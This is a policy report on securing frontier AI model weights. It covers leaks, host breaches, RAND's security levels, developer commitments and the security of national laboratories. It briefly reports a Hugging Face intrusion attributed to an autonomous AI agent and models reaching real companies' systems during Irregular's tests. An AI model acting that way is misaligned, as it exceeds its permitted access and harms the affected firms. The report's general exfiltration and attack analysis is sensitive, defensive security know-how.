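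In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their US Senate letter (2023), they complained of "seemingly minimal protections" and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what safeguards it had used against a leak. They also asked whether it had considered providing access through an API or a restricted environment on its own machines instead of handing over the files.

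The same two senators introduced a 2025 bill that would let the Energy Department request weights. The two positions are compatible, because giving weights to a classified testing programme is very different from giving them to people who fill in an application form. But the bill leaves open much of what the senators wanted Meta to explain.

### Mistral, 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The files were *quantised*, meaning that someone had rounded the weights to shorter numbers so that the model would run on cheaper machines. The model performed unusually well for an anonymous upload and used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that users guessed the name stood for "Mistral quantised" and speculated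 that Mistral itself might have leaked the model as a stunt.

On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said in a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduced that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the model. He didn't name the customer. The model was an old one that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few selected customers, and he said Mistral had distributed it "quite openly".

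Mensch said the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify a file's origin. He did not say whether the watermark led Mistral to the customer, but it could plausibly explain why Mistral was able to name a source within about three days, when Meta's statement had named none. A watermark can't recover a leaked file, but it can help a developer find the careless custodian, and the fear of being found may deter some people from leaking.

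Mistral made little effort to have the files removed. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still up when VentureBeat published its story. By then another user had already produced a good unquantised version. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, early testers found that the model matched or beat Mistral's strongest public model in most tests, and on one benchmark it beat everything except GPT-4. So although Mistral considered the model old, it was still close to the best that anyone could download.

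### How weakly Meta and Mistral protected these copies

SL2, near the bottom of RAND's security scale, calls for keeping weights on a small number of monitored servers. A researcher with LLaMA could keep it on a personal computer and copy it without anyone noticing. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the largest version is about 130 gigabytes and the whole family about 235, small enough to fit on one cheap portable drive. Less is known about how Mistral's customer stored its copy, but one employee leaked it, apparently without help.

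To leak the o3 weights from Los Alamos, someone would first have to reach the storage, which most users of the model presumably can't. They would then have to get a much larger file off a machine with no route to the public internet. They would also risk prison, whereas Miqu Dev received a mild remark about attribution.

Developers also tend to share models loosely when a leak would matter little to them. Meta let anyone download LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, less than five months after announcing the original. Mistral had already moved on to newer models when its model leaked. If either company had expected a leak to cause serious harm, it would probably have picked fewer recipients and watched them more closely. The two cases are therefore weaker evidence about closed frontier models than they first appear.

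In comments to the US Commerce Department, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Californian organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, did cite both leaks as precedents for weights becoming public against the developer's wishes. It also argued, much as RAND does, that weights are safer in fewer places. But its example was putting models on consumer devices, which means millions of unguarded copies, so it can't be used to estimate how much risk one more guarded copy adds.

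### Later incidents at hosts and contractors

As of December 2025, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report distinguishes theft from leakage, which is presumably why it doesn't count LLaMA and Mistral, whose weights seem to have leaked through people who had been given access. Several incidents in 2026 came closer to theft from a third party.

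The nearest case was at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that a criminal group had broken in and taken billing information and digital keys to customers' accounts. On 24 October intruders broke in again, this time through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. They ran their own program there and reached datasets and "other AI-related data", as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

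That phrase could cover weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, goes further and mentions "partially created" AI models among the things the attackers had reached in the earlier incident. If this single second-hand account is right, intruders at a model host gained access to somebody's weights, though they may not have copied them. It is also unclear whose models they were. Notion, one of the affected customers, had been using Fireworks to serve open-weight models, which anyone could already download. Neither report mentions a closed frontier model.

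How the intruders got in is more informative than what they took. Fireworks' customers had chosen to trust Fireworks, but the second incident exposed them through one of its suppliers, which many of them had probably never heard of. News also reached customers slowly. Notion first heard from Fireworks on 2 November, and learned on 6 November that the intruders might have reached its customers' data. If the files had been closed weights, a thief would have had a head start of nearly two weeks, counting from the second break-in.

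Hugging Face had an intrusion in July 2026, which it attributed to an autonomous AI agent system. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models, which reassures people who download them. But a developer who stores closed weights on someone else's server would need to know whether anyone had copied them, which is harder to establish because copying doesn't change the files.

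In April 2026 a worker at an Anthropic contractor used legitimate access to Anthropic's systems to get into Claude Mythos, a model the company had restricted because of its hacking ability, and then gave a small group of colleagues access. They had guessed the model's online address from Anthropic's naming conventions, which they knew from an earlier break-in at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers. Mercor's attackers had got in through a compromised open-source tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

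The group could use Mythos but had no copy of its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. In this report's terms, they were unauthorized customers, and the contractor was never a custodian. But information from one supplier helped them get past another company's protections, which is also a risk with custodians. A laboratory that receives a model also learns file names, addresses and procedures, and a leak of those might help a thief elsewhere even if the laboratory's own copy stays secure. A later break-in, in October 2026, raises the same concern. Friendly hackers testing defences got into Anthropic's internal staff chat on Slack through third-party flaws, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #192*, who does not mention weights.

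Criminals may also have less use for stolen weights than for stolen accounts. Greig's article describes what Google's investigators call "LLMJacking", in which gangs steal a company's login credentials and resell access to its AI models. Victims' bills have exceeded $100,000 in a day. A stolen account comes with the computers needed to run the model, which a thief who had only the weights would have to find. This may partly explain why criminals haven't been caught with a frontier model.

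### The tests run by Irregular

The evidence from outside evaluators is indirect. In 2026 Meta and Google disclosed that models had reached real companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, a security contractor. No weights were reported stolen. The incidents involved the models' actions, and a contractor can run such tests through an API without holding a copy of the weights.

People who run a dangerous test usually want a boundary between it and the outside world, much as a custodian wants one around the weights. If a model in the test environment can reach a real company's systems, the environment has a connection through which data could leave. Whether weights could leave the same way depends on whether they are stored in that environment.

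Irregular also has expertise in protecting weights. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's study of the subject, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. So an outside organisation's expertise is not enough to establish that an environment is closed. Somebody has to test the boundary, including at a government laboratory.

### Why the cases give no rate for hardened sites

LLaMA and Mistral show that outside holders sometimes leak. Estimating a leak rate would also require knowing how many outsiders held copies and for how long, so the senators were right to ask how many researchers had been approved. As an illustration, if Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 20 recipients, each would need a chance of nearly 5% to produce the same total. The leak is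 therefore equally compatible with many very reliable researchers and a few careless ones.

For classified sites the difficulty is the reverse, with no known leaks and very little experience. Take the 2% annual chance of theft that the earlier example assumed for a laboratory. To show with 95% confidence that the true figure is no higher, one would need *n* years of custody without a theft, where

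0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives *n* of about 148. Ten identical laboratories would take almost 15 years to accumulate that many clean laboratory-years. At the same confidence level, one clean year at one laboratory rules out only an annual chance above 95%. Los Alamos had been running o3 since at least August 2025, so its record by late 2026 was compatible with nearly any view of its security.

### Thefts that nobody would hear about

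The calculation also assumes that no thefts occurred in years when none were reported. This assumption is nearly true for leaks like LLaMA and Mistral, because the leaker wanted people to have the files. Strangers recognised Mistral's model within days by running it.

A state that steals weights has strong reasons not to publish them. Publishing would give the weights to its rivals and alert the developer, which could then fix the vulnerability before the next model arrives. If the state keeps the theft secret, it can run the model on its own machines, where no outsider sees the output, and perhaps steal the successor too.

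RAND's catalogue of attacks includes a few advanced state techniques that had no public evidence of use. RAND listed them because several experts testified that such attacks had happened.

The lack of reported thefts should therefore lower one's estimate of the chance that a theft has happened, but only slightly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a particular model, and that 5% of such thefts become public within a few years. If those years pass without a report, the estimate should fall only to about 49%.

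The public record is probably even thinner for national laboratories, because a laboratory that lost a model from a classified network could classify the loss too. A company that loses customers' data usually has to tell the customers, and some companies also tell the public. Fireworks published a notice about its break-ins and later updated it, and Notion also published a notice.

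## How well do AI companies and their cloud hosts protect the copies they hold?

Few thefts of model weights would become public, so anyone judging a company's security has to consider which attacks are feasible and which of those the company claims to stop. The easier the existing copies are to steal, the less risk a copy at a government site adds.

### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND built its 2024 list of 38 attacks from the security literature and from suggestions by the experts it interviewed. RAND kept an attack if it found a successful use against some digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or if several of them vouched for uses that had never become public. The list runs from exploiting out-of-date software to a military takeover of the building.

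The experts then estimated how feasible each attack was for each of five classes of attacker. RAND showed them the draft scores, collected objections and held in-person workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. RAND rejected claims that an attack was infeasible if a documented case contradicted them. Of the 32 people interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, so the scores partly reflect the judgement of people who work with these systems.

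RAND defined five classes of attacker by their resources. An amateur has a few days and up to $1,000, and a lone professional has several weeks and $10,000. A crime syndicate has ten experienced people, several months and $1 million. Its class also includes insiders, who have much less money but already have access. A routine state operation has about 100 people for a year, and a top-priority one has about 1,000 people for several years and up to $1 billion.

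A score of 1 means one operation has at most a 20% chance of success. Each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The table gives RAND's scores for seven of the attacks, against an average technology company with only basic defences.

| Attack | Amateur | Lone professional | Syndicate or insider | Routine state operation | Top-priority state operation |
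|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw that the victim has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaw that the software's maker does not know about | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking an employee | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure additional copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Supplier's equipment or services | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

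In the full list, 20 of the 38 attacks score 5 for a top-priority state operation and nine score 5 for a routine one. Thirteen score 4 or 5 for a crime syndicate or an insider. The fourth row is the most relevant to extra custodians, and its score rises from 3 for a syndicate to 5 for a routine state operation. But RAND meant copies that a company's own security team has neglected or forgotten, so the 5 doesn't apply to a guarded copy at another organisation.

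A score measures success at one step, and a theft usually takes several. The thief has to get into the network, gain enough privileges to read the files, and move terabytes out without being stopped. That makes the whole theft harder than succeeding at any one step, but the attacker can also choose among techniques at each step. If a theft takes three steps and the attacker has one technique for each, with a 70% chance of success, the whole operation succeeds about 34% of the time. With two such independent techniques for each step, it succeeds about 75% of the time. This is why RAND wants defences against every technique on its list.

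### Three of the attacks in more detail

A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed, which means that even a company that installs every update immediately remains exposed. According to RAND, brokers sell single zero-days for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so a crime syndicate could afford the cheaper ones. An earlier RAND study found that a median of five years passed between an exploit developer finding such a flaw and an outsider detecting it.

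Monitoring software and a modest second line of defence may stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but one who has 50 can probably defeat the monitoring as well. States can collect zero-days in bulk. China, for instance, requires people who discover flaws to tell the government before they tell the product's maker.

A second group of attacks targets the login details of people who already have access. The most valuable belong to the few with "break glass" access, which lets them reach sensitive systems in an emergency or for legal reasons. RAND's interviewees said such people may hold every relevant encryption key, even where ordinary staff face several layers of control. A thief who impersonates one of them may therefore be able to bypass those layers. Some people with this access work in legal departments and know little about computer security.

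The software that runs AI models is another weak point. In January 2024, researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data that another had left in a graphics processor's memory. That data might include model weights, and on a rented machine the two programs could belong to different customers. RAND also cites flaws in Ray, a program that many leading AI companies use to run models in production. Attackers used these flaws to compromise models and reach sensitive data. RAND attributes much of this to the speed of AI development, which leads engineers to build on components that nobody has audited.

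### RAND's plan for reaching SL3

RAND's 2024 study did not give enough detail for a company to tell whether it meets one of RAND's security levels. RAND called the study's benchmarks a rough tool for calibration, not a complete standard. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which RAND published on 25 August 2026, gives more detail for one level. It lists 262 controls against 31 attacks that RAND considers highly feasible, and says a developer can put the controls in place step by step within six to 12 months.

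The controls come from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which federal contractors already have to apply, according to *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* on the legal commentary website Mondaq. This should make the plan easier to adopt, since many security staff and auditors know the catalogue. It would also make commercial and government sites easier to compare, if both published how well they met the controls. An inspector can check each of the 262 controls, but would have to rely on opinion to decide whether a site is "highly protected".

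The main theme of RAND's 2024 outline of SL3 is to give attackers fewer ways in. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd's remark that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The outline calls for decoy systems that reveal an intruder and regular searches of the premises for unauthorised devices. An elite outside team, with access to the system's design and code, must try to break in and also play the part of a malicious employee. Suppliers must be about as secure as the company itself.

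SL3 is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, and RAND does not claim that it stops leading state hacking groups. It would still hinder a state by closing the easier routes and forcing the attacker to use scarcer tools, but how much is hard to say. Security teams often estimate the strength of a defence by the cost of developing an attack that beats it. RAND warns that this misleads when the attacker is a state, because a defence that would cost a newcomer $500,000 to get through may cost an intelligence service with ready-made tools very little.

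RAND's plan for reaching SL3 suggests that it thought at least some developers had not reached that level, but it does not establish that all of them fall short. In its study of how to protect research techniques, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the practices required at the lower levels.

### What Anthropic undertook to stop

In their safety policies, developers tend to name the attackers they mean to stop and say less about how they will stop them. Anthropic calls its tiers AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's similarly numbered levels. ASL-2 covers opportunistic theft of the weights, and ASL-3 covers sophisticated attackers who are not states. Anthropic explained in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had adopted ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having determined that the model needed it. In the accompanying report,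 the company wrote that the first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

The policy in force that month covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees, along with state programmes that target many organisations and don't use novel methods. Anthropic therefore did not claim to protect Claude's weights against a state that designed a new attack specifically for the company, which is the kind of attacker that worries governments most. Admitting this was reasonable, since RAND did not believe anyone could reach SL5 in 2024.

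Anthropic also narrowed its promise to protect against insiders. Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders its policy expressly excluded from that promise were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. According to Anthropic's record of changes, version 2.2 excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. It therefore excluded a very capable employee with a grudge and no foreign backing, whom the earlier policy had arguably covered.

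RAND's SL3 is stricter here. Its example of an insider the system should stop is a senior member of the research team, who seems likely to count as "sophisticated". A company could therefore meet ASL-3 as Anthropic defined it and still fall short of SL3. Anyone comparing a laboratory with a commercial site should check whether "3" refers to ASL-3 or SL3.

Under the policy, Anthropic itself would also assess whether the weights were "highly protected" against non-state attackers, and would deploy the model if it found that they were. Self-assessment has the advantage that the assessors know the system, and a developer can't publish a detailed description of its defences without helping thieves. But outsiders can't inspect anything except the policy, so they can only argue about its wording.

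*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and argues that this has to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies rent out AI computing on a huge scale and also develop AI models. A host already owns the building where the weights are running, so it doesn't need to break in.

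The post makes an argument about what Anthropic committed itself to and gives no evidence that any host has tried to take the weights. A host caught copying a tenant's most valuable files would lose many customers, and the damage would probably exceed the value of one model that would be out of date within months. Theft by a single corrupt technician at the host is easier to imagine than a decision by its management to take the weights.

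Anthropic's answer would depend partly on how it classifies that technician. If the host's staff count as insiders, the May 2025 amendment excluded the more capable of them from the promise. If they count as outsiders engaged in corporate espionage, the promise covered them and the post's argument has some merit. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so this may not apply to its current commitment. Whatever the wording, a developer that rents machines relies on another company's employees, whom it can't vet or watch as closely as its own.

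### Why commercial service is hard to secure

A company that sells access to a model has to keep it online all the time, which RAND treats as a basic constraint on how far anyone can isolate commercial weights. Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, weights stay on a completely isolated network "except for production use", an exception that covers serving paying customers. RAND wanted more research into special hardware that could serve customers at that security level, such as a sealed device that accepts questions and returns answers but cannot release the weights.

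Isolation also makes repairs harder. Under SL5, engineers may not connect outside equipment to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a live service. During an outage, that rule would be very expensive for a company with millions of paying customers. RAND warns that attackers may disrupt an important service, expecting staff to drop some precautions in the rush to restore it.

One of the SL4 measures, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, gives less protection at busier sites because the limit can't be lower than the legitimate traffic. Suppose a data centre is writing 200,000 answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second, with each token taking up about four bytes. The limit would have to be at least 40 megabytes a second, and a thief who could use all of it would get one terabyte out in about seven hours. At a site writing 100 answers at once, the limit could be as low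 as 20 kilobytes a second, and stealing one terabyte would take about 19 months.

A commercial host can recover much of this advantage by limiting each server's outbound data rate separately. If 1,000 servers share the work, each needs only 40 kilobytes a second, and a thief who controlled one would need more than nine months to copy the weights. But a thief who controlled many servers could take a different piece of the file from each. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Given this arithmetic, both groups could be right about different sites.

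Developers also have to load the weights onto the servers. For each new model, they send terabytes from central storage to every data centre that will offer it, over links fast enough to finish in a reasonable time. Restricting a server's output to a slow, one-way channel for text does not protect these links. A developer that releases a model every couple of months has to open them often, and each additional data centre is another place where someone might make a temporary copy and forget to delete it.

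Frequent changes also make the software harder to secure. At SL4, RAND wants the remaining points of entry to be few enough for people to review thoroughly, often by hand. This review takes time and goes out of date whenever engineers change the serving software, which a company competing on speed and price does continually. The purpose-built SL5 data centres that RAND has proposed avoid this problem by keeping the software unchanged, but a commercial service could hardly accept that restriction.

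### The case for the large cloud companies

Defenders of commercial hosting reply that the largest cloud companies have more security specialists than almost any government agency and install updates faster. RAND gives them some support, saying that an organisation gains various protections simply by using a modern cloud provider, and that at the lower security levels it is better off buying established products than inventing its own. An agency running old software on neglected servers would very likely be a worse custodian than a big cloud company.

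Fast updates protect against known flaws, which the first row of the table indicates are among the few weaknesses an amateur has a fair chance of exploiting. The cloud companies' speed at installing updates therefore helps a lot against amateurs, lone professionals and ordinary criminal gangs. It helps less against a state with a stock of zero-days, because no update exists yet for those flaws.

Large security teams haven't prevented serious failures either. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and keys, because an access token for its cloud storage gave wider permissions than intended. That is several times the size of a frontier model's weights. Attackers have also stolen or abused Microsoft's code-signing keys, which certify that software is genuine, several times. In the SolarWinds attack, a large espionage campaign that spread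 through a software supplier, the intruders forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud and used them to reach customers' data. RAND collected these examples to illustrate how attacks work, so they don't show whether Microsoft's security is better or worse than other companies'.

Much of the risk in a cloud comes from the customer. RAND cites figures showing that weak passwords account for nearly half of all security incidents on Google Cloud customers' accounts. A weak password can expose a customer's files even if Google guards its buildings well. A frontier developer should be more careful than the average customer, but it can also make configuration mistakes that its host would have no reason to notice.

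NIST addressed this division of labour in SP 800-239, a draft on AI data centres that was open for comment until 25 September 2026. According to Mondaq, the draft makes security the shared responsibility of the data-centre operator, the tenants and the model's owner, though it covers the operator's part in more detail. The draft is voluntary for private companies and is meant to inform later guidelines. Until those guidelines exist, developers and hosts mostly divide responsibility in contracts that outsiders don't see.

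Cloud companies can certify their services for federal use through a programme called FedRAMP, whose strictest ordinary tier is High. A service with a FedRAMP High certificate may still not meet SL4, because that tier is only one of RAND's many requirements for SL4.

The comparison should also be with a classified site rather than "most agencies", because nobody proposes to give frontier weights to a typical agency. The answer may then depend on who the thief is. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that in a given year leading states have a 60% chance of stealing a model from its existing commercial copies and criminals have a 5% chance. A new site with a 2% chance of losing its copy to each group would add 0.8 percentage points to the risk from states and 1.9 points to the risk from criminals. The argument that thieves could get the weights elsewhere therefore applies only to spies.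 A laboratory still has to keep out criminals, and watch its own staff, at least as well as a competent cloud company does.

### How other industries enforce security standards

Developers could close part of the gap themselves, but competition gives each of them a reason to delay, since security costs money and slows research, and the harm from a theft would fall largely on other people. Other dangerous industries have faced the same problem. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American schemes for enforcing security standards, in sectors including nuclear, chemicals and health care. Federal and industry bodies set up these schemes because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection.

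To work well, a scheme needed a set of requirements, a way to check whether firms met them, consequences for firms that didn't, and an organisation with authority, money and expertise. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more common. RAND's 262 controls could serve as the requirements for AI developers, but they come without an inspector or a penalty. Anthropic's 2025 policy had requirements and a form of checking, and Anthropic was in charge of both.

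Mitch and colleagues then compared four ways of applying these lessons to AI. They expect the most security from a law that makes standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models, with inspections, government break-in tests and the power to suspend operations. It is the only option they rate as a defence against states, but they also expect it to burden companies most. They rate certification by an industry body as medium-low on security, because a body that depends on voluntary members has to avoid driving them away. They rank voluntary cooperation with the government last, though it could still help in particular areas, for example by opening the government's staff-vetting programmes to developers.

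These ratings are judgements drawn from case studies and interviews, and an AI scheme might turn out differently. A nuclear plant has a fixed site and changes slowly, so an inspection remains valid for some time, whereas an AI developer may add a data centre or replace its serving software between inspections. A scheme that covered only the developer would also leave out its cloud hosts, which hold many of the copies.

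The remaining approach is for the government to use its position as a customer. Developers would have to meet security requirements before federal agencies could use their models. Outside assessors would check compliance, and developers that failed would lose their authorisation. Mitch and colleagues rate this approach as medium on security because a developer can avoid the requirements by not selling to the government, and very strict requirements might lead it to make that choice. One advantage for custody is that federal agencies could insist on SL3 at every commercial site that holds a model's weights without holding a copy themselves, since they could query the model through an API like ordinary customers.

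## How well do national laboratories and classified networks resist intrusion?

A classified network at a weapons laboratory is probably much harder to steal from over the internet than a commercial data centre. The same laboratory also has ordinary office and research networks, and foreign hackers have broken into Energy Department networks of that kind more than once. A promise to keep weights "at a national laboratory" could refer to either kind of network, so the security of the weights depends heavily on which one holds the files and how well its isolation works in practice.

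### What makes a site hardened

Fences, armed guards and badge checks protect a weapons laboratory, and the rooms that hold classified computers have their own locks and alarms. Staff leave their phones and other personal electronics outside. These measures stop a thief from walking in as a visitor and pulling out a drive or plugging a device into a rack. Big commercial data centres also have guards and locked cages, so a laboratory's physical security is only modestly better.

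The air gap makes a bigger difference, because a classified network has no connection to the public internet and an attacker abroad can't send anything to its servers. Unpatched flaws and zero-days, which score highly in RAND's list of attacks, are useless until the attacker has some other way in. An employee who falls for a fake email may give away her password, but the thief can't use it to log in from outside the network.

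Isolated classified networks often join sites hundreds of miles apart over encrypted lines, so an intruder at one site may have a path to the others. Some also have a few guarded links to less secret networks, through devices that inspect each file or let data flow in only one direction. A network with such a link is not fully air-gapped, and its safety depends partly on the device.

Software updates, data and model weights still have to get onto an air-gapped network, and people often carry them in on drives. Staff therefore label, log and scan each drive, administrators disable most of the ports that would accept one, and only a few people may copy files onto removable media. Once a drive has been in a classified machine, it generally counts as classified too. Without these controls an air gap would give little protection, since any user could carry data across it.

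An official must accredit each system before it may hold classified information. The official reviews a written account of the system's software, users and controls, and formally accepts the remaining risk. Many of the controls come from the same NIST catalogue that RAND used for its SL3 plan. Accreditation helps prevent forgotten copies, because somebody has to know that a system exists to approve it. But it can't reveal a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and the official may accept a weakness instead of having it fixed.

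| Route open at a commercial host | What closes or narrows it at a classified site | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw reached over the internet | Air gap | The same flaw, for anyone who gets code or a person inside |
| Stolen password | Air gap, logins only from guarded rooms | Passwords stolen by someone already inside |
| Tampering with machines on the premises | Guards, alarms, a ban on personal devices | Guards who miss or ignore an alarm |
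| Forgotten extra copy | Accreditation, logs of every drive | Copies left behind before the files crossed the gap |
| Doctored update or equipment from a supplier | Scanning and review before import | Malicious code that the scan doesn't recognise |
| Sending terabytes out | Air gap, limits on removable media | A drive carried out by someone with permission to use one |
| Bribed or planted employee | Vetting and supervision | Much of the risk |

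An air gap is better at keeping a large file in than at keeping malicious code out. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached machines with no internet connection, probably on a portable drive. The attackers wanted to sabotage equipment, so the code only had to travel one way, but a thief who wants model weights has to get terabytes back out. Academic researchers have made isolated computers leak data by flickering their lights or varying the speed of their fans. Even at 10,000 bits per second, which is fast for such methods, one terabyte would take about 25 years. These methods are therefore nearly useless for stealing weights, although at that speed they could leak a password or an encryption key in less than a second.

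A commercial model is not itself a state secret, so its weights get these classified-grade protections only while they are on the classified machine.

### Two kinds of laboratory computing

Only three of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are weapons laboratories, and most of the others mainly do unclassified research. Their supercomputers exist to serve outside scientists, who log in over the internet from universities around the world. Such a machine needs thousands of accounts, and its operators can't vet every laptop that connects.

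In May 2020, attackers used stolen login details to break into academic supercomputers in several European countries, apparently to mine cryptocurrency in some cases. They did not need a zero-day. The operators of ARCHER, then Britain's national academic supercomputer, took it offline. If frontier weights had been on such a machine, an attacker with administrator privileges could have copied them with an ordinary file transfer. A large transfer would not have looked strange, because scientists use these systems to move large datasets.

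A laboratory may run both classified and unclassified machines, and a machine may change from one to the other. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that Venado spent its first year on open work, such as materials science, disease treatment and the reliability of electricity grids, before joining a classified network. The laboratory also wrote in August 2025 that researchers there and at other national laboratories regularly used OpenAI models for hundreds of applications. Much of that use may not involve a local copy of the model. But a laboratory that already runs a model on one machine will face requests to run it on the next, and the next machine planned at Los Alamos was for basic science.

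Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill could put weights on either kind of system, since it sets no security level for storing them.

### What outside attackers have reached

The SolarWinds espionage campaign reached the US Energy Department in 2020. The hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, had hidden a back door in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, so organisations infected themselves by installing the updates. Politico reported suspicious activity on networks at several parts of the Department, including the Sandia and Los Alamos laboratories. That December, the Department said that the malware had stayed on business networks and had not affected national security functions, including those of the NNSA, which oversees the weapons laboratories. By that account, the hackers did not reach classified systems. But the Department made the statement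 within days of learning of the attack, while the investigation was still under way and about nine months after the back door began circulating.

In July 2025, hackers exploited a zero-day vulnerability in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents within an organisation. Microsoft blamed groups based in China. The Department of Energy confirmed that the attack had affected it, including its National Nuclear Security Administration, but said that only a very small number of systems were hit. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the intruders were not known to have taken any classified information.

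The Department attributed the limited damage partly to its wide use of Microsoft's cloud service. The flaw affected the version of SharePoint that customers run on their own servers, but not the version that Microsoft hosts. In this case, the Department's internet-connected systems were safer with a commercial host than on its own servers.

Attackers reached classified systems in 2008. At a conference in March 2026, Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA in 2008, recalled that a five-person team investigating suspicious activity had found 1,500 pieces of Russian malware on a classified Defense Department system. He said the breach was contained and patched within 42 hours, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026).

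William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, had given a less reassuring account in 2010. He wrote that the infection began when someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and that the code spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems. According to press accounts, the full clean-up took about 14 months. The two versions may be compatible, if Alexander meant that the team stopped the spread within 42 hours and others spent the following year finding infected machines. The Pentagon sensibly banned removable drives for a while, in effect admitting that its staff had routinely carried them between networks.

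Public accounts don't establish whether any data left the classified network. Lynn described the infection as a foothold from which data could have moved to servers under foreign control. To get there, the data would have had to be carried out on a drive to a machine with an internet connection. Small documents might well have left this way unnoticed, but terabytes of weights would have needed several large drives or a great many trips.

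The fourth case was a physical break-in. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, where the United States stores its weapons-grade uranium. They reached the outside wall of the storage building, painted slogans on it and waited for the guards. That August the Department of Energy's inspector general reported several failures, including cameras that had been out of order for months and guards who were so used to false alarms that they responded slowly to the real ones.

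The activists did not enter the building or reach any classified system, and they weren't trying to, so the Y-12 intrusion provides little evidence about the inner layers of protection at such sites. But it weakens the assumption that a plant's armed guards and alarmed fences work as designed, since Y-12 should have been among the best-guarded places in the country. An official who accredits a room for frontier weights will rely on the same kinds of cameras and guards.

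SolarWinds also allows a rare comparison of the two kinds of custodian, because the same hackers targeted both in the same year. Microsoft admitted that they had entered its internal systems and viewed some of its source code, one of a software company's most sensitive assets. As far as is publicly known, they reached only business networks at the Energy Department. One campaign is thin evidence, and the Department was reporting on itself. Still, the result is consistent with the SharePoint case if the important factor is whether a system is online. The hackers reached connected systems at both the company and the Department, but they do not seem to have reached isolated ones.

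### What the inspectors keep finding

The Department of Energy's own auditors found weaknesses in the security of its unclassified networks. The Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) lists 33 findings for fiscal year 2025, 13 of them repeated from earlier years. The inspectors made 73 recommendations. Managers at two locations rejected nine of them, but the inspectors kept those open.

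Some of the weaknesses concerned access controls, which determine who can open which files. The DOE Office of Inspector General attributed these partly to managers who had not recognised the risk of people having access they shouldn't have or don't need. The number of insiders with access to model weights can grow unintentionally in the same way, such as when a technician gets access for one job and keeps it after the job ends.

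The previous year was no better. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), which covers the NNSA, credits the Department with fixing some known weaknesses. Exchange Monitor, a nuclear weapons trade publication, reported that the inspectors had looked at 29 locations and that the Department had closed 19 of 63 earlier recommendations, leaving 44 open. The inspectors added 79 more, according to the federal news site ExecutiveGov, bringing the total to 123, about twice the number at the start.

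The accounting firm KPMG examined the Department of Energy's overall management of cybersecurity. Only a short version of its work is public, in the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026). KPMG found that the Department had not completed an inventory of its information systems, and that it had outdated contracts and requirements for its main contractors and their subcontractors.

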